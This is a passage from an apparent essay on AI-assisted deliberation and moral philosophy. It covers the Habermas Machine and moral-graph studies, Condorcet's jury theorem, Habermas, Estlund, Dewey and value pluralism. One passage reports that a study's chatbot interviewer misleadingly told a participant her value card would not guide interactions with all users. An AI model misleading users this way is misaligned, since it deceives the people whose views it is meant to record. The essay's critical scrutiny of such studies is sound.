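Google DeepMind's system works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes wording they can all accept. Its designers named it after Habermas, who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) reports experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK.

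Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member spent five minutes writing an opinion in private. One language model used the opinions to draft many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write a revised set. A whole round took about 15 minutes.

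Suppose the second model predicts these rankings of three drafts, A, B and C, for a group of five.

| Predicted ranking | Members |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 |

Only one member ranks draft B first, but three of the five prefer it to A and three prefer it to C, so it wins. The election favours compromise when a group is evenly split, but it can't protect a lone dissenter. If four members had ranked A first, A would have won whatever the fifth thought.

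The round of criticism partly makes up for this. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions about that much weight. The weight rose to 36% in the revised statements. Participants still preferred the revised statement to the first about two thirds of the time, so the system wasn't simply pleasing the minority at the majority's expense.

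To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and a bonus for statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's in 56% of comparisons. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. None of the mediators was a professional, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced facilitator.

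The researchers also measured how far each group agreed about the issue itself, as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement didn't change. But those groups never held a discussion, so the comparison doesn't establish whether the machine does better than an ordinary conversation. Groups also seemed to converge when they had preferred a human mediator's statement, so private mediation may matter more than AI.

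Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for such assemblies, found 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and considered nine questions. Most of the other participants in the research came from a crowdsourcing site, although *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a survey of AI tools for deliberation, describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample.

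Agreement within groups rose as before, and on some questions the views of separate groups shifted in the same direction. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier went from 39% to 51%. The evidence for shifts on national pride, the minimum wage and net zero was weaker, and views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. However, the assembly had no expert witnesses or briefing phase, so its members learned about prisons and asylum only from what other members wrote.

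### Insight or good writing

Klingefjord and colleagues make the bolder claim that a person who moves from one value to a wiser one has learned something, which is close to saying that participants discovered the wiser value. Tessler and colleagues claim only that people who disagree can endorse the same words. The council could use the Habermas Machine to find a statement about AI companions that most residents accept, even if nobody learned anything about loneliness.

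The bolder claim holds only if participants recognised wisdom rather than responding to a well-told story. GPT-4 wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. It could presumably have written an equally good story in reverse, about a parent who indulged a child's curiosity and learned that nothing gets finished without discipline. A fair test would show the reverse story to half the readers. If most of them approved of that change as well, the arrow would reflect the writing rather than a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people, and suggest replacing the stories with real ones from participants' interviews.

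They also point out that the graph was coherent, with only one small loop in which each value was judged wiser than the next. That is some evidence that people weren't approving comparisons at random. But GPT-4 had already selected which values might plausibly improve on which others, so some of the coherence may come from GPT-4 rather than from people's judgments.

Another of their results is ambiguous. Participants chose from a mixture of cards the ones that would be wise to apply to their question. They chose cards from interviews about that question 38.2% of the time, and cards from interviews about the other two questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that the values carry over well to new situations. But if a card from the interviews about the Capitol riot suits a girl considering an abortion just as well as one from the interviews about abortion, it may be too general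 to help much with either. The software had also selected cards similar to each participant's own value, which could explain the result.

By definition, a value is "wiser" if a person who has learned to choose by it finds that she no longer needs the old one. A story cannot fully show this. Amish districts sometimes watched a device in use for years before deciding about it, and the embryo juror who valued life with a genetic condition had lived with it for decades. Someone who reads a paragraph about a fictional parent has much less to go on. The researchers could ask participants a year later whether they had tried the wiser value and kept it.

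Good writing may also have helped the Habermas Machine. After 60.3% of rounds, participants reported that their view hadn't changed, yet after 66.6% of rounds, they thought the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. So in at least about 27% of rounds (60.3 + 66.6 − 100 = 26.9), participants kept their view but thought the machine expressed it better than they had. This is useful to people who find writing difficult.

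### Agreement on vague statements

People can endorse a statement because it doesn't commit them to anything. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example of "the wage should be fair", which may win wide support but scores badly for quality. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, warns that methods based only on agreement may favour "anodyne or abstract" statements over ones concrete enough to use in a peace agreement.

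Outside judges rated the Habermas Machine's statements as more informative than those of the human mediators, which is a partial answer. But a statement can be informative about what a group thinks and still leave open what to do. Researchers could test for this by giving members a specific case after they endorse a statement. If everyone endorsed "AI companions should support human contact", the researchers could ask whether the council should buy an AI companion for a woman whose only regular visitor is her neighbour. An even split would suggest that the wording had hidden their disagreement.

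The risk grows with the size of the group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, accept that seeking endorsement from a large group might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". They propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could check the statement at each stage, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But a detail that matters to only a few tables could be lost in the two later rounds of compromise.

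The moral graph is less vulnerable to vagueness because its cards list specific things to attend to. The researchers designed it partly in response to the vague principles that Anthropic's experiment produced. It also doesn't have to produce agreement on every question. Participants thought curiosity improved on discipline as a way to motivate a child, but they didn't rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since each seemed important in its own way. A value pluralist would approve of leaving those two unranked.

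Some critics object to aiming for agreement at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that a machine built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself never made consensus the goal of discussion. Tessler and colleagues had already replied to a similar worry in their *Science* paper, saying that a group statement can report a range of opinions and that members may endorse it as a fair record of "settled disagreement". Their reply is reasonable, but the experiments rewarded statements for gaining approval, and a frank account of a disagreement may not gain the most.

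### Whether AI is choosing the values that guide AI

The moral graph can also be criticised as circular. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards, merged similar values and wrote the stories, and the finished graph is meant to guide the training of language models. If GPT-4 leaned towards certain values, later models could learn them from a graph presented as a record of what the public thinks.

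One published interview shows how this could happen. A participant began by saying abortion is murder. The chatbot asked her several questions about a time when she thought she was pregnant, then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that this would mean encouraging Muslims and Buddhists to follow a false religion. The chatbot answered that her card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users". This was misleading, because the project's purpose is to guide a model that everyone uses. She accepted the card "only with fellow Christians", but the card in the published transcript doesn't include that condition.

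Her card joined a branch of the graph whose winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth". Under this value, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with her faith and her own conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues see the result as less ideological than her opening statement. But an Amish bishop would probably not agree that personal growth is wiser than obedience to the church. The winning value reflects an individualistic view of faith, and a chatbot that has to please users of every religion might well lean towards it.

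GPT-4's leanings didn't dictate the outcome, because participants could argue with the chatbot and readers could reject its stories. Human interviewers also influence people, but a hundred interviewers have different biases that partly cancel out, whereas one model has the same bias in every interview. The researchers could measure the effect of this bias by repeating the study with models from other companies. If the same values won each time, the results would be more likely to reflect the public's views, although models trained on similar text may share some biases.

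Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the alternatives are worse. Developers who train a model on vague instructions leave it to apply its own unstated idea of "good", while anyone can inspect a graph and trace a winning value back to the interviews. This is a strong point in its favour, provided that people do inspect it. They also hope that a far more capable AI could one day add new values to the graph, and that human beings could check its reasoning. The checkers would then have to judge a value from a story written by the system that proposed it. (The institute's wider programme, full-stack alignment, extends to institutions as well as models.)

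The Habermas Machine is less circular, because people rank the actual statements and the result goes to other people rather than into a model's training. But members see only the drafts the system predicts they will like. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues note that these predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves less clearly. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

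### Whether people leave better able to deliberate

Both teams mainly asked whether participants endorsed the result. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, thinks this leaves out much of what deliberation is for. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, July 2026) argues that deliberation also builds capacities that weaken without use, and lists seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Vulnerability here means the courage to share feelings, tolerate conflict and take in other people's experiences.

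One way to judge a tool is by what people can do without it after using it. A person who has trained with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one, so the abacus complements her ability. A tool competes with an ability if people get worse at the task once the tool is gone. On this view, an assembly loses little by letting AI translate or take notes, and it may reasonably let AI write a first summary that members then revise. But if AI makes sense of the discussion for the members, they lose the activity that was supposed to teach them something.

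Chwalisz and colleagues put the Habermas Machine in the last group. Its users never meet, so they don't have to face anyone they disagree with, and the institute doubts that the process counts as deliberation. It contrasts this with the Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, where members heard from people the law had affected. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the DeepMind experiments, similarly argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues grant that a private process may build less trust and empathy, but say that it can also make people more candid and that a human facilitator could use the machine's statements as drafts.

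By the same standard, the moral graph has mixed results. Its interviewer asks people to explain what they care about, which exercises self-reflection, and 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values. But the chatbot then writes the card, and Chwalisz and colleagues quote a warning from Shutaro Aoyama, who helped to build a similar interviewing tool in Japan, about "ventriloquism with good UX" (user experience), meaning that a system can compose a coherent view for someone and present it as that person's own. The participant who had to keep defending her view of other religions may have experienced something like this.

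DemocracyNext has not shown that its criterion gives the right answers in practice. Chwalisz and colleagues admit that few of these tools have been adequately tested, so they mostly reason about likely effects. They cite a study in which ten minutes of AI help left people worse at mathematics and reading tasks once they lost access to it, but that result may not apply to listening or compromise. One of the paper's authors also runs Dembrane, whose software the paper presents as a good example. Researchers could get better evidence by assigning some groups to the Habermas Machine and others to a human facilitator, then asking all of them to discuss a new question without help a month later.

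There is also a case for tools that require less time and effort. Most residents will never spend several weekends on a citizens' assembly, and 15 minutes with a machine may be better than no say at all. *Habermolt* (2026) lets AI representatives deliberate for people, on the grounds that even AI-mediated discussion requires them to read, write and come back. Chwalisz and colleagues reject this kind of delegation because it exercises none of the seven capacities. More convenient tools may not attract more people, however. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

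How much the lost practice matters depends partly on what makes a life go well. A hedonist could accept delegation if it led to policies that made people happier. For a perfectionist, reasoning with others about how to live is itself part of a good life, so a person represented by an AI would miss out on that part of a good life even if the AI reached the right answer.

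## Whether agreement after deliberation is evidence of what is good

Practice at deliberating may be valuable in itself, but a council that convenes a panel also needs to know how far to trust the panel's conclusion. Suppose 21 residents spend several weekends discussing AI companions, and 17 conclude that company is worth little to a person who has nobody to care for in return. Whether their agreement is a reason to believe this depends partly on what sort of claim it is. Realists, constructivists, expressivists and relativists would each give the council a different answer.

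### If there are moral facts to discover

A moral realist thinks the panel is trying to find out something that was already true or false. In 1785, the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed that groups can be much better at this than individuals. His theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Everyone must have the same chance of answering correctly, and it must be above one half. People's errors must also be independent, meaning that one person's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

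Take three judges who are each right 60% of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, since any of the three may be the one who errs. So the majority is right about 65% of the time. For any odd number of judges *n*, each right with probability *p*,

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

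where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

A large group of people who tend to be wrong is therefore almost certain to be wrong.

Under the same assumptions, we can calculate how much the result of a vote should change our minds. If each resident is right 60% of the time whichever answer is correct, each vote for the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against cancels one vote for. A result of 17 to 4 leaves a net 13 votes for the claim, which multiply the odds by 1.5¹³, or about 195. Someone who thought the claim was equally likely to be true or false should now be more than 99% sure it is true. If the residents are right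 only 40% of the time, the same result is equally strong evidence that the claim is false.

The figure of 195 is unreliable for a real panel because the members' errors are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several causes that affect members together, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot or noisy room. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't remove these causes.

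Suppose the briefing and witnesses are reliable three times out of four. Each member is right 70% of the time when the evidence is reliable and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which is still 60% overall (0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60). But a majority of 11 is now right 71% of the time instead of 75%, and a majority of 101 is right 75% of the time instead of 98%. Extra members can't raise this above 75%, because most of them are wrong at the same time whenever the evidence is misleading. A vote of 17 to 4 now multiplies the odds in favor of the majority's answer by only about 3, since it mainly shows which way the evidence pointed. The moral graph may have had a similar weakness, because the same chatbot interviewed everyone.

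Deliberation makes members' errors more alike because they share sources. Seventeen votes after a long discussion may therefore contain less independent evidence than seventeen votes from strangers, though each vote is probably better informed. OpenAI's participants never met, so they were closer to the independence that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes. A council could keep some of that independence and still gain from discussion by recording members' private views before they meet.

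Even independent judges are useful only if they are right more often than not. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that people can easily do worse than a coin flip, because their opinions tend to form a system, and if the system is bad they can be wrong nearly every time. In a society where most people are sexist, for example, a majority vote on what makes a woman's life go well could be much less reliable than tossing a coin.

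We can't check whether a panel's past judgements about the good life were right more than half the time unless we already know the right answers, whereas we can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather. We could test the panel on questions that now seem settled, such as whether slavery was wrong, but people brought up after the question was settled would pass easily. We could also test how well members predict facts, such as how lonely residents will feel after a month with a chatbot, but a psychologist may make such predictions very well without having any special insight into how much friendship matters.

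An outvoted member has a further reason to doubt the result. Estlund argued in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that she can treat her disagreement with it as evidence that the other voters are less reliable than she had thought. He also imagines a deck of 1,000 cards, each with a moral statement on it, and you know that exactly 999 of the statements are true. You draw the statement that physician-assisted suicide is sometimes permissible, a question on which you had no firm view. Estlund thinks you could reasonably accept that the statement is almost certainly true and still not make that judgement yourself.

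That seems too strong if it means you have no reason to believe the card, since you would surely bet on it. But you wouldn't understand why the card was right or know what to say about a slightly different case. The eighty-year-old woman's son would be in much the same position if the council told him only how the 21 residents had voted. A widower's account of what it was like to stop being needed would help him more, because he could compare it with his mother's life.

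### If the right kind of agreement makes a claim true

Constructivists don't have to check a panel's conclusion against facts that hold regardless of what anyone would agree to. Habermas's discourse ethics is the best-known account of how agreement could make moral rules valid. Its central idea, the discourse principle, is that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion.

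The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists strict conditions for such a discussion. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, make or question any claim, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may coerce anyone else. Participants must also say what they really believe and give reasons when asked. Habermas adds that everyone affected must be able to freely accept the rule's foreseeable effects on each person's interests. He wants people to test this together because a person can't reliably imagine lives very different from her own (Habermas 1998).

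Nobody has ever held a discussion that included everyone affected. The people affected by embryo editing include children not yet conceived, so somebody has to speak for them. Habermas allows participants to represent absent people by imagining their points of view. Critics answer that if two people may imagine what everybody else would say, one thoughtful person could do the same alone.

A constructivist therefore faces a dilemma. If she holds that actual agreement makes a claim true, she has to accept whatever frightened or unequal groups agree to. The people whom Bhutan had driven out couldn't answer its survey about the national dress code, and their absence can't make the code good. If she holds that only ideal agreement makes a claim true, a real panel's agreement is at best evidence of what an ideal discussion would conclude. The council then faces Condorcet's problem again, because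 it has to ask how often real panels reach the correct answer, which here is the ideal agreement.

Estlund argues that a panel does not always become more reliable with each step towards the ideal, because once some of the ideal's conditions fail, meeting the others can make it less so. In the British embryo jury, for instance, giving extra time to the critics who appeared only on video would have departed from equal treatment, but it might have brought the jury closer to the conclusion it would have reached in a fair discussion.

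It is also unclear how participants should decide whether to agree. If a rule becomes valid only when everyone agrees to it, they cannot decide by first asking whether it is valid. Habermas can say that they consult their own interests and values, but then much of what makes the rule acceptable exists before they agree.

Habermas distinguished moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions about flourishing, such as "What is the good life for us?" He thought discussion could answer ethical questions only within communities that share values. On this view, an Amish district can work out what a good life is for its members, but a panel representing a whole country can't do so for everyone in it. Several philosophers, including Hilary Putnam, have argued against this distinction, partly because people's ideas of their interests depend on what they think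 a good life contains. For example, deciding whether a rule about embryo editing is fair to deaf people requires some view of whether deafness is a misfortune.

### Estlund's middle position

Estlund wants to explain why people should obey a democratic decision they think is wrong. He argues that fairness doesn't fully explain this, because nothing could be fairer than tossing a coin, and few people would feel bound by a law Parliament chose that way. But if a decision had authority only when it was correct, everyone could ignore the decisions they disagreed with.

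Estlund compares democracy to a criminal trial. A jailer should not release a properly convicted prisoner just because he privately thinks she is innocent. The verdict binds him even if it is mistaken, because trials tend to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Trials would lose that authority if they reached verdicts at random. On Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a political decision can likewise have authority because it comes from a procedure that does better than chance. The procedure must also be the most reliable of those that can be justified to every reasonable point of view.

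The justification requirement is meant to rule out government by experts. Some people may well know more about justice than others, but Estlund says this doesn't make them anyone's boss, since others can reasonably doubt that they are experts. He also sees little moral difference between voting and letting a randomly chosen citizen decide each question, if the results are as good, so his theory doesn't exclude a panel that the council chooses by lottery.

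This is much less than Condorcet promised, and Estlund considers that an advantage. The outvoted residents can still think the panel was wrong about company. They only have to accept that the council may spend its money on volunteer visitors first.

Estlund's position still depends on panels doing better than chance. In his earlier essay, he lists conditions that might make this likely. Participants should, for instance, address justice rather than their own group's advantage, come from varied backgrounds, and judge arguments without regard to who makes them. They should also share a conception of justice. But members of a panel on flourishing usually disagree about the standard itself as well as how to apply it. The Amish come closer to meeting this last condition because they accepted a common standard at baptism, but their backgrounds are not varied enough.

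### If there is nothing independent to discover

According to expressivists, a resident who calls one-sided company nearly worthless is voicing an attitude. If there is no fact for her to get right, Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply. The council would then learn from the vote of 17 to 4 that most of these residents, once informed, share the attitude.

Expressivists can still say that the residents learned something. They may have learned facts, such as that a companion's effect on mood tends to fade within a month, and changed their attitudes as a result. They may also have noticed a conflict in their attitudes. A man might want his mother to have a companion and then realise that he would feel insulted if his own children offered him one. The expressivist philosopher Simon Blackburn argues that people can even admit that their values might be mistaken. On his view, they mean that they might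 give those values up if they became better informed, more sympathetic, or improved in some other way they would approve of.

However, people who join a cult usually approve of how they have changed too. An expressivist can reply that we should judge a process of change by the standards we held before it began. Most people would be glad to learn that they had changed their minds about embryo editing because they heard someone describe living with a genetic condition, but less pleased if the reason was that everyone else in the room was friendly and disagreed with them. This test is useful, but it relies on people's earlier standards being reasonably good.

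Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. A group may not know in advance what its own standards require, but it can find out by deliberating or by experience. By their own standards, the Lancaster Amish might have been right to give up home telephones and the neighbouring Mennonites right to keep them. But relativists have to say whose standards count when members of a group disagree. A council that serves Amish families, Catholics and hedonists can't learn what to do by asking what its standards require, because the people it serves have different standards.

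### What changes when people deliberate

On all these views, people can learn facts by deliberating. It is less clear whether they also change their values. In 1994, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Roger Jowell studied about 300 people from a random sample who spent a weekend in Manchester discussing crime with one another and with experts. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%. That is mainly a belief about what works, and the researchers linked changes in opinion to what participants had learned. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer followed twelve Australian jurors who considered the future of a road through a rainforest. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they visited the site and heard witnesses than while they debated with each other.

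Deliberation can also change people's views on questions that depend more on values, but not necessarily in the same direction. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about sixty people in two Colorado cities to discuss same-sex civil unions, affirmative action and a climate treaty. People in Boulder, who were mostly liberal, met in small groups with other liberals, and people in Colorado Springs met with other conservatives. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, and members of the same group agreed more with each other. If there is a correct answer about civil unions, people in at least one city moved away from it while becoming more united.

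Better organisation can keep groups of like-minded people from becoming more extreme. In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä grouped opponents of immigration together but gave them balanced information, rules for discussion and a facilitator. These participants became more favourable to immigration. This shows that the design of a discussion can affect which view a group comes to share, but not that the participants were right to change their minds.

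The membership of a group can also affect whether it agrees. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked more than 3,000 people in live audiences to judge controversial moral scenarios and then discuss them in groups of three. Groups that reached agreement often included one person who was confident in a moderate view and others who were less sure of their extreme views. The moderates had the most influence on the result. Since the truth may not lie in the middle, agreement reached this way shows that mediation succeeded but is only weak evidence that the group's judgment is right.

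These researchers mostly asked about policies, and people can change their minds about a policy because of facts or values. Researchers could separate the two by asking a conditional question before and after the discussion, such as "If a companion left her just as lonely but more cheerful, would it be good for her?" Someone whose answer changes has probably revised a value and not only a prediction. The embryo jury came close to this by assuming that editing would work perfectly. The jurors' growing support therefore can't have come from more confidence in its accuracy, though it could have come from greater trust in regulation.

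### Testing values by living with them

Dewey would not have expected a panel to settle such a question by discussion alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he stopped looking for an ultimate end and sought a way to improve our value judgements, which he saw as tools people need when their habits no longer work. A person judges what would be good to do, acts on that judgement, and revises it if she is dissatisfied with the result. On this view, the panel's conclusion is a proposal for the council to try, and the vote matters less than what residents learn by living with the result.

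Dewey falls somewhere between the realists and the expressivists. Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that Dewey thought value judgements could be true or false in a pragmatic sense, without believing in specifically moral facts. He also rejected any fixed standard outside human conduct, such as God's commands. An Amish bishop could agree with Dewey about judging a telephone by its observed effects on a congregation, but not about judging the commands of scripture the same way.

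Dewey still valued discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he thought that how people form a majority matters more than the fact that there is one. People affected by a policy often notice consequences that its makers missed. A panel that met again after a year could hear from the residents with companions, their families and the neighbours who no longer called.

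One objection is that somebody has to decide whether the consequences are good. If the woman spends a cheerful year with her companion but sees her neighbour half as often, a hedonist may call the trial a success and a perfectionist may call it a failure. Dewey can reply that their standards are also open to revision. The perfectionist might find that the woman now tells better stories and has more to say to her sister. After watching her for a year, the hedonist might find that her cheerfulness seems shallower than he expected. People can revise one standard at a time while relying on the others, much as scientists use some instruments to check the rest. But this doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

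Some values are also hard to test safely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes moral progress, in Dewey's view, as revising our judgements in light of the widest consequences for everyone. A church can disconnect its telephones after a few years if they cause trouble, but parents can't undo an edit to their child's genes, and the child may pass it on before anyone knows all of its effects.

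### When technology changes the people who judge it

Technology poses a particular problem for Dewey's method because it can change the standards people use to judge it. Philosophers call this technomoral change. Danaher and Sætra (2023) argue in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* that technology affects morality by changing people's decisions, relationships and perceptions of situations, for example by adding options or making new kinds of relationship possible. Once parents can test or edit an embryo, having a child with a serious genetic disease may start to look like a choice they have to justify. This is close to Sandel's fear that people would come to see bad genes as somebody's mistake.

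New devices can also change people's concepts. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) gives the example of brain death. Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after her brain had stopped working, doctors and families had to decide whether she was still alive, and the older idea of death did not clearly settle the question. Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors discuss the same case, along with the contraceptive pill and the early pregnancy test, and argue that such moral uncertainty helps explain why some technologies are so disruptive. This uncertainty is a good reason to convene a panel and to treat its first answer as provisional.

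Suppose after five years the woman prefers the companion to her neighbour, because it never complains and never needs a lift to hospital. By her new standards, the companion has been a success. She may have learned that the neighbour's visits were never worth much, or she may have lost the patience that made them worthwhile. Her satisfaction fits both explanations. We can't simply prefer her old standards either, since technology sometimes improves our values. Many people now think their grandparents were wrong about what women should want from life, and contraception probably helped them see it.

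One way to make progress is to compare communities that adopted a technology with similar ones that didn't. The Old Order Mennonites and the Amish of Lancaster County, for example, could observe each other. If people in both communities can recognise a loss, it is less likely to be an illusion created by either group's habits.

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) raises a related problem about individual choices. She imagines that you could become a vampire. A friend who has become one tells you that no human can know what it is like. You can't compare the two lives properly because you don't know what one of them would be like. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could not have known without it and also changes your core preferences or goals. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Someone who doesn't want children may become a devoted parent,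 and it is unclear whether she should decide by her present preferences or by those she would come to have.

If Paul is right, a panel can't simply ask its members to imagine life with a new technology and vote on it. Testimony from users is of limited help. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that you can hear a long description of durian fruit and still not know how it tastes or whether you would like it.

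Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives Elizabeth Harman's reply that someone who helped bring up a much younger sibling already knows a lot about being a parent. Amy Kind argues that imagining an unfamiliar experience is a matter of degree, so a person can start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. These replies are fairly convincing about AI companions, since most people have talked to a chatbot and many have felt lonely. They are less convincing about gaining or losing a sense, or being a person whose parents chose her genes.

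Statistics may not avoid the problem. Even if half of all new users say that a companion made their lives better, the woman may not know that she has a 50% chance of saying the same. Sarah Moss argues that a person can know this only if she can rule out belonging to a group with quite different odds. The woman can't rule that out, because the trials so far have mostly involved students and other younger adults.

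Some transformations are also hard to notice because they happen gradually. Paul's example is love, in which no single step seems to change anyone very much. A companion could change the woman in the same way, without her ever facing a clear decision about whether to change.

The council could partly address this by interviewing the same residents before they get a companion, a year later, and again if they give it up. People who have given it up can compare life with and without it, although they aren't typical, since most had some reason to stop. If several said they hadn't noticed how few people they were seeing until the companion was gone, the panel would have reason to discount the contented reports of people who still had one. If instead they missed it and wanted it back, even after seeing more of their neighbours, the 17 residents who thought such company worth little would need to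 account for that.

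## Deciding together when conceptions of the good conflict

The 17 residents who thought one-sided company was worth little and the four who disagreed might all have been careful and well informed. Perhaps the majority cared most about being needed and the minority about comfort, both of which are real goods. In that case, more evidence might never lead them to agree, and the council would still have to decide what to buy.

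### Several goods and no common scale

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought such conflicts were a permanent part of human life. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he attacked the old belief that all genuine values must ultimately fit together. Liberty can conflict with equality, and justice with generosity, even among wise people who understand both values. Even someone who chooses well between them loses something real. Berlin also thought the belief in a final harmony was dangerous, because people who expect to reach it can justify almost any sacrifice on the way.

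Critics have often called this relativism, but Berlin disagreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he compared relativism to taste in coffee. One person likes it white, another likes it black, and there is nothing more to discuss. A relativist takes the same attitude to human sacrifice. A pluralist thinks people can recognise the worth of values they don't live by. For example, a Londoner who would never submit to an Ordnung can see what an Amish woman gains from living among people who depend on her. Berlin also believed human beings share a core of values, which is why they can agree that slavery is wrong. Other values differ between cultures but fall within a "human horizon", the range of conduct people can make sense of, which excludes worshipping wood simply because it is wood.

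This defence is incomplete, because understanding alone doesn't separate pluralism from relativism. As the encyclopedia points out, I can understand why you like black coffee without seeing any reason to drink it myself. Berlin also has to mean that other people's values have some claim on us. He held that values are both human creations and objective, but didn't fully explain how they could be both. His best answer is probably that some things are good for people because of what human beings are like. On that view, a panel would be mistaken to ignore loneliness altogether, but might not be mistaken to give comfort somewhat more weight than mutual care.

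### When a small improvement doesn't settle a choice

Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher at Oxford, gave a well-known example of goods without a common scale. A person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. But the two careers are not equally good either. If they were, an extra week's holiday from the law firm would make the legal career better than the musical one, and few people think a week's holiday is enough to decide between them.

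Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out several ways to resist the argument that two careers, for example, are incommensurable. Someone choosing between them may not know enough about them. Or "better" may be vague in the way "bald" is, so that in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one career is better. Ruth Chang accepts that the careers are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they are still comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par".

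A choice between incommensurable options can still be rational. Amartya Sen defended a rule that only forbids choosing something worse than an available alternative. This rule allows either career, and it would allow the council to choose either visitors or chatbots. A stricter rule, requiring a choice at least as good as every alternative, would rule out both careers.

The weaker rule can cause trouble over time, especially for public bodies. Suppose the council starts with volunteer visitors, then replaces them with chatbots a little worse than the ones it first considered. Later it replaces the chatbots with a visiting scheme a little worse than the original. The council could defend each decision, but the residents end up with a worse version of what they had. An individual can avoid this by committing herself to music. A council can commit itself too, but its members change, and new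 ones may not feel bound unless their predecessors wrote down their reasons.

Raz also thought that comparing some goods can damage them. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. He took this to show that a person who treats companionship and money as exchangeable is incapable of that kind of companionship, not that companionship is worth more than money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions such as marriage. Even so, Raz gives officials reason to be wary of putting a cash value on a neighbour's visits, though they must still budget for volunteers.

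### Rawls and Raz on what a state may support

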